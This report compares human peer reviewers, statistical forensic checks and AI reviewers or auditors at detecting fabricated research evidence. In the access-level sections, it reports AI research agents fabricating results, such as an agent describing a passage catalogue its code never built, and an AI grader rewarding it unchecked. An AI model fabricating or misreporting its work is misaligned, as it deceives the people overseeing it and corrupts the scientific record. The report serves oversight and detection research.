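# Detecting fabricated evidence: AI overseers compared with human peer reviewers

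## What is fabricated evidence, and what does a reviewer get to see?

In science, fabricated evidence means data or results that nobody obtained, such as blood pressures that no one measured or a computer experiment that never ran. Journals and conferences mostly rely on peer review to decide what to publish. An editor sends the manuscript to a few researchers in the same field, who write back with criticisms and a recommendation, and the editor decides. These human peer reviewers judge whether the study asks a sensible question and answers it properly, but they usually assume that the study took place.

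Alongside peer review, there are now forensic checks, which look for traces of fabrication in numbers, images, references or files but don't assess scientific merit. Language models read manuscripts and write reviews, and some AI systems also inspect data and code. AI research systems (sets of AI agents that design and run experiments and write the paper) have started to produce work of their own. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) lists AI-generated papers, written with varying amounts of human help, that passed review at workshops of ICLR 2025 and at the main ACL 2025 conference, two venues for AI research. It has therefore become a practical question whether AI can catch fabricated evidence better than human reviewers do, and whether it still could if a capable AI had fabricated the evidence.

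Writing a good review, finding honest errors and detecting fabrication are separate abilities. A human or AI reviewer can write very good reviews and still be useless at detecting fabrication, and we learn little about one of these abilities by testing another.

### Fabrication, falsification and honest error

*Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), issued by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), binds every institution that receives the department's Public Health Service research money. It defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification is tampering with materials, equipment or processes, or changing or omitting data, so that the record no longer represents the research accurately. Under these definitions, a doctor commits fabrication by inventing forty patients, and falsification by treating forty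 patients but deleting the data of the five who got worse.

The rule excludes honest error from misconduct but doesn't define honest error. HHS proposed a definition in 2023 and dropped it after commenters objected that it made nothing clearer. Here the term has its ordinary meaning, a mistake by someone who believed the record was right, such as a misplaced decimal point or a mislabelled column. To find misconduct, the institution or HHS must show that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice and acted "intentionally, knowingly, or recklessly".

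Falsification differs from error in what the researcher knew, and a manuscript contains almost no evidence about that. Twenty duplicated rows in a spreadsheet could come from a botched merge of two files or from someone copying rows to make a trial look larger. Even when the data are certainly invented, it may be unclear who invented them. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) describes a submission whose authors said that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. If that was true, the authors were perhaps reckless, but they did not fabricate the data themselves.

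*Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values*, a re-examination of randomised trials in spine journals, concludes that checks can show that a publication contains errors, impossible values or patterns that randomisation would not produce, but only an investigation can establish why. Investigators can secure the original records and interview people. Under the HHS rule, they can also treat a researcher's refusal to hand over records that the researcher claims to have as evidence of misconduct. Reviewers can do none of this. Like software, they can hope to detect a false record, but finding out who lied requires a later investigation.

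Research on AI-written papers often ignores intent. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) counts any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as a fabrication. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) counts settings that differ from the configuration file, and references with wrong bibliographic details, as "fabricated results". Some of those mismatches are surely just bugs. *SciCoQA* (2026), a test set of such mismatches, uses the more neutral term "paper-code discrepancy". Where this report cites results from studies that use the broad definition, "fabrication" has that broad meaning, and the rates are not comparable with rates of human misconduct.

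### What arrives on the reviewer's desk

A reviewer normally receives the manuscript with its tables and figures, and perhaps a supplementary file, but seldom the underlying data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) examined 68 randomised trials that reached peer review at the journal *Anaesthesia* over nine months. 78% of the manuscripts had no statement about whether individual participant data (the row-by-row records behind the paper's averages) were available, and 97% had none about the availability of statistical code.

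When the journal emailed to ask, 87% of authors nonetheless sent participant data, though only 35% clearly sent code. In six trials (9%), the request alone prompted authors to report errors in their own manuscripts, and one group withdrew its paper without sending anything. Bramley suggests that a journal has leverage at this stage that other researchers lack after publication, which seems right because the authors still want the editor to publish their paper. So custom is part of the reason reviewers see so little. But reviewers might not have time to go through the files, and Bramley did not check whether the data reproduced the published numbers.

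### One invented trial at five levels of access

How much fabrication anyone can detect depends heavily on what they have access to. We can divide access into five levels: the prose, the summary statistics and figures, the raw data, the code and execution logs, and an independent repetition of the work. Suppose an author makes up an entire trial of a drug against nausea after surgery, including the patients. In the paper, eighty patients at one hospital, forty on the drug and forty on placebo, rate their nausea in whole numbers from 0 to 10.

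A checker who has only the paper's text and the public trial registry can notice implausible or inconsistent claims. For example, a trial might have reportedly recruited eighty patients in three weeks at a small hospital, lost none of them to follow-up, and been registered after it ended. *Checklist to assess Trustworthiness in RAndomised Controlled Trials (TRACT checklist)* (Mol, Lai and colleagues, 2023) turns warning signs like these into 19 questions, some of which also draw on the summary tables. It recommends that editors consider a fuller investigation, including the participant data, when a majority of the answers raise major concerns. A checker can also find references to papers that do not exist by looking them up. But a fabricator who knows how real trials run can write an ordinary methods section, and honest trials can look odd.

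Once reviewers can see summary statistics and figures, they can start to catch numbers that the author typed straight into a table. Suppose forty patients in the drug group rate their nausea in whole numbers, and the paper reports an average of 3.46. Scores that add up to 138 average 3.45, and scores that add up to 139 average 3.475, so no set of forty scores could average 3.46. Software can also compare figures and find an image that the author copied from another paper. But Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* that checks of arithmetical consistency find nothing if someone invents plausible patients and then calculates the statistics correctly.

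**Raw data.** If the nausea trial's author invents eighty rows of data first and computes the averages from them, the table will add up. But people who invent rows by hand get bored and start copying, which shows in the spreadsheet. Carlisle, an anaesthetist who edited for the journal, had taken one trial through five revisions to publication in 2019 before he analysed its participant data. The file had 536 rows and 91 columns, and when he sorted it by age, height and weight, he could see several copied segments. Five rounds of careful editing had missed them because they could not be detected from the manuscript. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, 2024) likewise found that identifying problematic trials frequently depends on participant data.

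**Code and execution logs.** A more careful fabricator would use a program to generate the eighty patients from realistic distributions, with no copied rows or impossible values. The program's code would reveal the fabrication if the checker could get it. An execution log, the automatic record of what a program or AI agent did and what results it produced, might also reveal it. The equivalent record in a hospital might show that somebody entered all eighty patients in one evening.

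This level matters most for computational research, where the code is more or less the experiment. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which proposes a method for auditing agent-written papers, describes the typical case, in which a paper names a real dataset but its code generates synthetic data. In a stranger case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an AI agent comparing two historical texts reported a "robustness check" in which it had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code it had run contained no catalogue, only ten or eleven scores per text that the agent itself had assigned. An AI grader gave the report full marks without ever comparing it with the code.

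Access at this level is also patchy. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, found that 83% of the systems release code, but only 38% release the run traces and random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) that others need to repeat the runs exactly. Logs can also be edited. Luo and colleagues edited them to plant flaws for an experiment, and hiding a flaw this way need not be harder, unless someone other than the researcher keeps the log.

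**Independent repetition** is needed if the author has forged the logs as well, because the files may then contain no sign of fabrication. For the nausea trial, someone else would have to give the drug to new patients, which takes years and a large budget. Many computer experiments can be repeated in some hours on a suitable machine. Repetition can expose an invented result however good the paperwork is, but it tests whether the claim is true, not whether the author did the work. An invented result will replicate if the fabricator guessed correctly, and an honest team's result won't if it came from a lucky sample.

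### AI reviewers, AI auditors and scalable oversight

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a manuscript and writes a review or a score, usually without data or code. Like a human reviewer, it works at the first two levels. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) states that such a reviewer would have no way to tell if an AI research system had fabricated all of its ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time). An AI auditor gets the data, code or logs, often with tools to run them, and checks whether the reported results are real. Either is called an "AI overseer" when people rely on its judgement to check the work of humans or other AI systems.

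This last use is based on the idea of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI work that people cannot fully check on their own, usually with help from other AI systems. If an AI research system produces more experiments in a week than its owners can read, they must trust it, slow it down, or have another AI check it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

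Fabrication is an awkward case for this kind of supervision because developers can use the supervisor's verdicts to train the system. If a developer had trained the agent on the grader's full marks for that imaginary robustness check, the agent would have been rewarded for making it up. An overseer that judges only how convincing a report is could therefore make AI research systems worse, and nobody reading the reports would notice.

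### How to tell whether a check works

Four measures recur in the evidence. Sensitivity is the share of fabricated items that a check flags, and the false positive rate is the share of genuine items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are fabricated. The base rate is the share of all items examined that are fabricated. When the base rate is low, even a check with a modest false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms.

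Luo and colleagues tested how access to more material affects a reviewer's accuracy, though they studied methodological flaws in AI-generated research, such as selective reporting, rather than fabrication. They assembled 200 cases for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without, and asked a language model to say which were which. Given only the paper, the model flagged 47% of the flawed projects and 44.3% of the sound ones. When it also had the logs and code, it flagged 78.3% of the flawed projects and 30% of the sound ones. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is old by now, so the absolute numbers are probably out of date. The difference between the two conditions is more interesting, because only the access changed.

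That gap can also distort comparisons between humans and AI. An AI auditor with the full logs may outperform a human reviewer with only a PDF, even if it is no better at the job. People with the same access do well too. In the audit for *FARS* (2026), an automated research system, human reviewers checked every claim against code, logs and raw outputs, and found untraceable numbers and other problems that ordinary review cannot expose. A fair comparison gives humans and AI the same items and access.

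It also needs cases where the truth is known. Researchers can plant fabrications in genuine work, though these may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones, or they can have people establish the facts case by case. *RECLAIM* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published machine-learning results, comes close to the right design. Three human graders scored all 396 runs using the same files and scoring rules as the AI auditor, without seeing its verdicts. Measured against the human grades, the auditor's "reproduced" verdicts had an F1 score (which combines sensitivity and precision) of 0.82. However, only one person graded each run, so some of the disagreements may be the human's mistake. Chen and colleagues had experts examine only the items their tool had flagged, so they could measure its precision but not its sensitivity.

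An evaluation has to count false alarms as well as catches, since a check that flags every paper has a sensitivity of 100%. Mo and colleagues note that wrongly flagging a trial delays legitimate evidence, wastes reviewers' effort, and damages the reputation of people who did nothing wrong.

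## How often do human peer reviewers miss fabrication, and why?

It is hard to measure how often human peer reviewers miss fabrication, because a fake that gets past them looks like any other paper until someone exposes it. Researchers have mostly measured how many planted flaws reviewers catch, which is easier. They add flaws to a manuscript, send it to a journal's usual reviewers, and count how many each reviewer mentions.

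### Manuscripts with planted flaws

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, made up a trial of a migraine treatment, wrote a paper about it with deliberate errors, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*, added flaws to a real paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, to see whether either measure improved the reviews.

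The largest of these experiments took place at the *BMJ*. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) sent reviewers three spoiled papers over several months. After the first paper, some reviewers received training at a one-day workshop or from a self-study package. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reported which errors the reviewers found.

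| Experiment | Reviewers | Planted flaws | Average found | Effect of blinding or training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | about 3.4 of the 10 major flaws | not tested |
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 (of 420 invited) | 8 | 2 | none from hiding authors' names or signing reports |
| Schroter and colleagues | 607 | 9 major, 5 minor in each paper | 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the 9 major flaws | training added up to one major flaw, for a while |

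Reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the serious flaws. In the test by Godlee and colleagues, no reviewer found more than five of the eight flaws, according to the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*. In the test by Baxt and colleagues, 68% of reviewers did not realise that the results didn't support the conclusions.

Training reviewers didn't help much. On the second *BMJ* paper, reviewers with training found about three of the nine major errors, and reviewers without it found about two. Six months after training, the difference was smaller and no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for how well each reviewer did at the start. Cochrane, which compiles reviews of medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

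These counts probably understate what the reviewers noticed. One reviewer, who had not known that the manuscript was a test, later wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that they had called the paper unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look for more if the editors wanted a fuller report. This review scores badly against eight planted flaws, but it gave the editors the advice they needed. Most *BMJ* reviewers also recommended rejection, and even in the untrained group, 76% did so for the second paper.

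Journals also use more than one reviewer. If three reviewers work independently and each has a 29% chance of finding a particular error, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find it. The real figure would be lower, because reviewers tend to find the same easy errors. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected the *BMJ* papers had spotted the biased randomisation, but they missed most of the other flaws. An ordinary sample of reviewers might do worse, because the *BMJ* reviewers were volunteers who knew that they were in a study, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

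A bigger limitation is that the planted flaws were mostly errors of method, so these trials only indirectly measure how well reviewers detect fabrication. A careful reader can find biased randomisation in the text, but someone who invents a trial has no reason to describe a flawed method. Reviewers probably detect competent fabrication much less often than these errors.

The *BMJ* trial included a small, accidental test of whether reviewers notice tampering. Some reviewers searched the literature and discovered that the manuscripts came from published articles. A few of them realised that somebody had deliberately corrupted the text, and looked harder for errors. Others assumed that the paper must be good because a journal had already published it.

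Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used errors already present in a published study instead of planting them. These were closer to the signs that fabrication leaves. The study, of stem-cell treatment for heart failure, contained 39 discrepancies, or pairs of statements that could not both be true. One table gave a figure of 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, which is impossible because each patient makes up 0.5%. The study also recorded patients attending check-ups after they had died. It had survived peer review, public criticism and a second statistical review.

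Cole and colleagues recruited 260 readers in seven countries and told them to check a paper's tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of readers found none. No reader noticed that the numbers implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart-failure scale that starts at 1. Half the readers were medical students, which weakens the result, but the other half also found a median of zero. Published researchers who spent at least the median time on the paper still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

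Such contradictions can be honest errors, but most of these readers would probably not have caught a fabricator who left 39 of them in a paper.

### A fake paper sent to 304 journals

For *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* (*Science*, 2013), the journalist John Bohannon wrote a program that generated hundreds of versions of an invented study, each reporting that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells. He submitted them to 304 open-access journals, which charge authors instead of readers, under the names of imaginary scientists at imaginary African institutions. Biologists at Harvard helped him make the flaws obvious but boring. For instance, the caption of the main graph claimed that the effect depended on the dose, but the data showed the same effect at every dose.

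By the time *Science* went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it, so 62% of those that reached a decision accepted it. The other 49 were defunct or still considering it. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign of peer review. Only 36 submissions drew comments on any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon sent nothing to subscription journals, so we can't tell from his test whether open-access journals are any worse. He told Retraction Watch that he had considered including subscription journals, but that they usually take months to decide, and sometimes more than a year (*Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*, 2013). His sample was also skewed towards bad journals. Nearly half the publishers came from a librarian's blacklist of "predatory" publishers, and 82% of the blacklisted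 ones that finished their review accepted the paper, compared with 45% of publishers in a reputable directory of open-access journals.

Bohannon mostly measured whether a journal reviewed papers at all. A journal could reject his paper for its missing controls without suspecting that its author did not exist, so his 98 rejections don't count as 98 detected fabrications. *PLOS ONE*, whose checks Bohannon praised as the most rigorous, asked the fictional authors about the treatment of animals and then rejected the paper for its scientific quality.

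### The Surgisphere papers

In May 2020, two of the most prestigious medical journals published studies based on a database from Surgisphere, a small Illinois company that claimed to collect patient records from hospitals around the world. The *Lancet* paper reported that, among about 96,000 people with covid-19, those who took the malaria drugs hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine died more often. The World Health Organization then paused its own trial of hydroxychloroquine. The paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*) concluded that certain blood-pressure drugs did not make covid-19 more dangerous. Surgisphere's founder, Sapan Desai, was a co-author of both papers.

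Both papers went through ordinary confidential peer review. Medical Brief reported that none of the *NEJM*'s reviewers saw the raw data. It isn't clear that the other authors knew the data much better. The editors pointed out that Mandeep Mehra, the lead author, had signed statements that he had access to all of it. But Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel (2020) explain in their retraction notice for the *Lancet* paper that when doubts arose, they had to bring in outside reviewers to establish where the database had come from.

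Researchers with no connection to either journal raised the alarm. James Watson, of the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit, began with the statistics in the *Lancet* paper. Patients on the drugs had died about twice as often as the others, a suspiciously large difference, and the authors had used only two crude measures to adjust for how ill patients were. An open letter to the journal added that the paper had no ethics review and no statement on sharing data or code, *The BMJ* reported. INGSA's *Unreliable data*, a repost of the *Guardian*'s account, describes how another researcher, Carlos Chaccour, also found anomalies when he looked closely at Surgisphere's work.

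Watson said in an interview in Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy* that none of his group had read the *NEJM* paper carefully until afterwards, because it was outside their field. When they did, they saw that Surgisphere's British hospitals had supposedly treated more covid-19 patients than there were in all the hospitals of the United Kingdom. The Turkish numbers had the same problem.

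Hundreds of researchers signed the open letters, according to *The Scientist*. Surgisphere refused to give the auditors the full dataset, citing confidentiality, and on 4 June the authors retracted both papers. The *Lancet* retraction came 13 days after publication, whereas Mo and colleagues put the average at about 34 months.

The auditors never got the database, so they could not establish how much of it, if any, was real. Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, nevertheless called the paper a fabrication. Watson and the other critics initially had no better access to the data than the reviewers did. They compared the numbers in the papers with public records, and a reviewer could have done the same.

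### Why reviewers miss it

Watson's group was already suspicious when it found the impossible patient numbers, whereas reviewers normally assume good faith. Hakan Arslan, the editor of a journal that accepted Bohannon's paper, saw the episode as a breakdown in trust, not a failure of peer review, because editors believe that what authors send them is correct. Readers apparently find it hard to stop assuming good faith. When Cole and colleagues asked their readers what they had done, only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables, although that was their task. Many had read the results for possible conclusions, as they would with any paper.

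An author's reputation may increase this trust. Henry, in *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*, describes an experiment at an orthopaedic journal in which reviewers were more likely to recommend a mock paper when it carried distinguished authors' names. This effect could have helped the Surgisphere papers, since Mehra was a respected Harvard cardiologist. But Godlee and colleagues found that reviewers who knew the authors' names were more likely to recommend rejection, so the effect probably depends on who the authors are.

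Reviewers also seldom receive the data. Mo and colleagues note that when editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* examined the participant data from 153 trials, they judged that 44% contained false data. But lack of access can't be the whole explanation, because the contradictions in the stem-cell paper and Surgisphere's patient numbers were all in print.

Detecting fabrication also takes time. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent a little under two hours on a paper on average, according to the figures in *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, and in that time they had to read it, judge it and write a report. Cole and colleagues needed what they call prolonged analysis to compile their list of discrepancies, and their readers still found two more. Readers who took longer tended to find more, though the correlation was weak (0.22). Asking every reviewer for a whole day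 would add a lot of work to a system that already took an estimated 15 million hours by 2010, according to *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial*.

Most journals ask reviewers about the merit of a study, not whether it happened. In a 1997 survey of clinical journals in the Peer Review Congress abstracts, 97% of the editors who replied gave high ratings to criteria such as the validity of the data. Yet only 42% of their journals' review forms covered statistical issues, and 7% covered the assessment of measurements. Some forms have changed since. After Surgisphere, the Lancet journals began to ask reviewers explicitly whether they had concerns about research integrity, *The Hospitalist* reported. They also required a data scientist to review studies with very large datasets. Harlan Krumholz, a cardiologist at Yale, doubted that the changes were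 realistic and contrasted transparent public datasets with privately owned ones like Surgisphere's.

Finally, reviewers gain almost nothing from alleging fabrication. Journals seldom pay them, and because review is confidential, a reviewer who correctly suspects fabrication gets no public credit. A mistaken accusation could seriously harm an innocent colleague. It is much easier to recommend rejection on ordinary grounds.

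Editors may also ignore a reviewer who objects. Maria Raimo, a chemist in Naples, told Bohannon about a manuscript so poor that she took it for a joke. She complained to the editor-in-chief, but the journal published it anyway. When the stem-cell paper's editors learned that numerically identical data had appeared elsewhere as a randomised trial with 578 patients instead of 391, they issued a notice of partial duplicate publication. These are only anecdotes, but a reviewer who knew of them would have little reason to take the time to build a case. Volunteers who examine papers after publication have instead done much of the detection work, as Mo and colleagues describe.

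### Is it fair to blame peer review?

Horton told *The New York Times* that peer review was never intended to detect outright deceit, and that an author who sets out to mislead can do so surprisingly easily. This is a reasonable defence of peer review in general, because reviewers cannot inspect a hospital's records.

This defence is weaker for the Surgisphere papers. Their weak statistical adjustment would have been a problem even if every patient had existed, and reviewers are supposed to find such problems. Chris Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, told the Science Media Centre that the failure to resolve such basic concerns raised serious questions about the standard of editing at both journals. According to Medical Brief, Eric Rubin, the *NEJM*'s editor, conceded that the journal should have had reviewers "who would recognise the problem".

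Jerome Kassirer, a former editor of the same journal, went further and argued that the journals had failed if outsiders could detect what their reviewers had missed. That standard seems too strict. A prominent paper gets thousands of readers, and a few of them will happen to know how many covid-19 patients Turkey had, but no editor can reliably pick those people in advance.

Peer review also gets too little credit for the fabricated papers it stops. Suppose reviewers turned away 80 of every 100. Retraction records could include only the other 20, so anyone who judged peer review by those records would think it had stopped none. Journals may not know about the 80 either, because an editor who rejects a paper for weak methods has no reason to find out whether the data were real.

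After one journal rejects a manuscript, however, the author can send it to another. If each journal independently has an 80% chance of rejecting it, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will accept it. One journal that rejected Bohannon's paper suggested another from the same publisher, which also rejected it. A real fabricator could also use the reviewers' comments to repair the paper before trying again.

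## Which statistical checks expose invented numbers?

The readers of the stem-cell paper overlooked a percentage that they could have ruled out by dividing by 200. Statistical checks make such arithmetic routine, so nobody has to suspect a problem first. Some checks need only the numbers printed in a paper, but those that require the raw data find far more.

### Checks on the printed numbers

The simplest check is the GRIM test ("granularity-related inconsistency of means"), which Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed in 2016. It ruled out an average of 3.46 in the nausea trial. Suppose 28 people answer a question with whole numbers, and a paper reports their average as 5.19. A total of 145 gives an average of 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21, so the reported average is impossible.

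GRIM works best on small groups. The possible averages for N people are 1/N apart, so only about N of the 100 possible two-decimal endings can occur. Someone who picks the decimals at random therefore has roughly a 1 − N/100 chance of picking an impossible average. That chance is 72% for 28 people, 60% for the forty patients in each group of the nausea trial, and zero for 100 people. Averaging over several questions has the same effect as adding people, so if each of the 28 people answers three questions, they count as 84 and the chance drops to 16%. GRIM also doesn't work for measurements such as weight, which don't come in whole numbers.

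When Brown and Heathers tried GRIM on 260 psychology articles, only 71 reported numbers that it could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible average and 16 contained several. Fabrication is unlikely to explain all of these failures, because honest papers can fail too. Authors make typing errors, participants skip questions, and someone may report eating three and a half slices of pizza when the researchers expected a whole number. The position of the failures in a table can help to identify the cause. A single impossible average is probably a slip, several in one row suggest missing answers, and several in one column suggest that the paper gives the wrong group size. Failures scattered across the table are more worrying. Papers from Brian Wansink's Food and Brand Lab at Cornell University about a pizza buffet contained many impossible averages, and the raw data later showed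 misstated sample sizes and miscalculated values.

SPRITE, a related method, reconstructs datasets that could have produced the printed numbers. It needs the average, the standard deviation (how spread out the answers are), the number of people and the two ends of the scale. The program starts with any set of whole-number answers that has the right average. It then raises one answer and lowers another by the same amount, which leaves the average unchanged, and repeats this until the standard deviation also matches. Repeated runs produce many candidate datasets, and a person can look at what they have in common.

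Suppose the nausea trial has forty patients with an average score of 3.45 on the scale from 0 to 10. The standard deviation is largest, at 4.77, when 13 patients score 10, one scores 8 and the rest score 0, so a reported value of 5.10 would be impossible. A value of 4.50 is possible, but every dataset that fits it has at most five patients with scores between 3 and 7. An editor could reasonably ask why so few patients reported moderate nausea. But SPRITE can't identify which of the candidate datasets is the real one, and a fabricator who picks an ordinary standard deviation will pass.

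A third program, statcheck, recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Psychologists usually report it in a fixed format, next to the test statistic and the degrees of freedom (a number that depends on the sample size), which together determine the correct p-value. If a paper reports "t(38) = 2.10, p = .004", the correct p-value is about .04, so the authors either mistyped it or changed it to make the result look stronger.

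Michèle Nuijten and colleagues ran statcheck, a program she wrote with Sacha Epskamp, on more than 30,000 psychology papers and found at least one inconsistent p-value in half of them. The developers later compared the program with more than 1,000 results that they had checked by hand, and reported an accuracy of over 95%. In a reanalysis, Thomas Schmidt calculated that statcheck scored 95.9%, but that a program that never flagged anything would have scored 95.4%, because only 5% of the results were inconsistent. By his estimate, about 60% of statcheck's flags were correct, and it caught about half of the inconsistent results. It missed many of the others because it ignores tables and any result that departs from the standard format. Most medical journals use other formats, so the program is of little use for clinical trials.

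All three checks look for contradictions, so none of them catches a fabricator who invents the patients first.

### Carlisle's test of baseline tables

Another check is to compare the two groups in a randomised trial as they were before treatment. Chance alone decides which patients get the drug, so the groups should differ in age, weight and so on by about as much as chance predicts. People who make up the data for both groups are bad at imitating chance, and often make the groups too alike.

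Carlisle developed a test for this. Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, describe how it works. The checker takes the average, standard deviation and group size for each variable that the researchers measured before treatment, and calculates a p-value for the difference between the groups. Because printed averages are rounded, the checker calculates it in two or three ways and keeps the value closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious one. The last step combines the variables. Each p-value becomes a z-score (a distance from the middle of the bell curve), and the combined score is

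Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₖ) / √k

where k is the number of variables. Suppose a trial reports five variables, and on each of them the groups match so closely that only 10% of honest trials would do better. Each z-score is 1.28, so Z is 5 × 1.28 / √5, or about 2.87. An honest trial would exceed this roughly once in 500 times, although no single line of the table looks odd.

In 2012, Carlisle applied the method to the trials of the anaesthetist Yoshitaka Fujii, and after the investigation that followed, 172 papers were retracted. The evidence was strong partly because it accumulated over so many trials. Carlisle later tested 5,087 published trials and found around 80 papers that raised concern, according to Akst's *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed*. He thought some authors had probably falsified their data and others had made mistakes.

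A very small p-value does not show whether false data came from deceit or error. *NEJM* investigated PREDIMED, a large trial of the Mediterranean diet, after the test gave a p-value below 10⁻²¹. The researchers had not randomised some participants properly, and they retracted the paper and published a corrected version. Carlisle attributed every other case of false data he had detected up to then to deceit.

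The test also flagged many of the 568 trials that Klang and Olsson checked, all indexed in PubMed in February 2022. If every trial were properly randomised and the method's assumptions held, 10% would land in the most extreme tenth of results, but 26.2% did. The groups were too different in 18.3% of trials and too alike in 7.9%, where chance predicts 5% for each, so most of the surplus came from groups that were too different.

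Some of these will be false alarms. Authors often confuse the standard deviation with the standard error, a smaller number that measures the precision of an average, and Klang and Olsson estimate that this could explain about a fifth of the extreme results. The formula also treats the variables as independent, so if heavier patients also have higher blood pressure, the test counts some of the same evidence twice. When Klang and Olsson assumed a correlation of 0.8 between all the variables in a trial, the share of extreme results fell to 9.2%, about what chance predicts. They think a correlation that high is unlikely, which seems right, but even at 0.4 the share was only 17.1%. A flag from this test therefore gives an editor good reason to ask for the data, but little basis for concluding that the numbers were invented.

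Rounding can also make genuine data look suspicious. With 200 patients in each group and a standard deviation of ten years, the average ages of two genuine groups will round to the same whole number more than a third of the time. Levayer, Chew and colleagues (2023), in *Characteristics of baseline frequency data in spinal RCTs*, therefore avoided averages and tested only counts, such as the number of men and women. Of 167 trials from spine journals, five had extremely similar groups, when about two would be expected by chance. One of the five came from a research group whose work was already under suspicion. Another had randomised patients separately in each country, which makes the groups more alike, and a third had only 15 patients in each group. Levayer and colleagues note that the test would miss a researcher who ran a genuine trial and altered the outcomes afterwards, because the baseline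 table would be real.

### Digits and copied numbers

Invented numbers often have unusual patterns of digits. If researchers measure something precisely enough, every last digit from 0 to 9 should appear about equally often, whereas people who make up numbers tend to favour some digits. Honest staff also produce uneven digits when they round blood pressures to the nearest ten, so the checker has to know how they took the measurements. First digits follow a different pattern, Benford's law, under which about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. The law only holds for numbers that range over several orders of magnitude, so it is useful for checking financial records but not patients' ages.

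Invented numbers sometimes leave a visible pattern in a paper's printed tables. One trial that Carlisle examined reported 32 counts, such as 26 of 100 patients with no nausea, and every count was even. If odd and even counts were equally likely and independent of each other, the chance of this would be about one in four billion. Counts in a real trial are not fully independent, but 32 even counts would still be very unlikely. Doubling the results from half as many patients would produce the same pattern.

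Comparing a paper with the author's other papers can reveal more than any test on the paper alone. Mol, Bordewijk and colleagues (2024), in *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials*, examined one gynaecologist's trials. Two papers on anaemia in pregnancy shared 65 values, 27 in the baseline tables and 38 in the outcome tables, although the trials tested different treatments and one had 66 women while the other had 120. In another paper, the four treatment groups had 20, 21, 22 and 23 women with one complication, and 16, 17, 18 and 19 with another. The author replied that all the data were lost. The journal retracted both anaemia papers 30 months after Mol and colleagues raised concerns.

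### What Carlisle found in the spreadsheets

Carlisle's baseline test can use about five variables from a typical trial report, while the spreadsheets for the trials he examined had a median of 4,559 cells. As an editor at *Anaesthesia*, he checked all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020, and he obtained individual participant data for 153 of them.

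He coloured the cells to highlight outlying and repeated values, plotted each column in its original order to look for repeated sequences, and sorted the rows in various ways. He also deleted the digits before the decimal point and looked for repetition in the rest, which would expose anyone who had copied a column and changed only the whole numbers. He then used simulations to estimate how often such patterns would arise by chance. He classed data as "false" if they were copied from elsewhere in the spreadsheet or from a published paper, if the values were impossible, or if the calculations were wrong. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought the false data would have led to its retraction.

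| | Trials | With false data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With participant data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without participant data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |
| All | 526 | 73 (14%) | 43 (8%) |

Mo and colleagues describe the 26% as fabricated, as do Mol and colleagues in their paper on the TRACT checklist. But Carlisle used "zombie" for trials whose authors, in his view, had compromised science "by lying or being incompetent", so the category covers incompetence as well as fabrication. Some of the false data in other trials were probably honest mistakes. The journal published two such trials after helping the authors correct what looked like minor, unintentional errors.

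The study shows that the baseline test is a weak filter. Of the 73 trials in which Carlisle found false data, 61 (84%) had an unremarkable baseline table, with a p-value above 0.01. A journal that asked for spreadsheets only when the table looked odd would have missed those 61.

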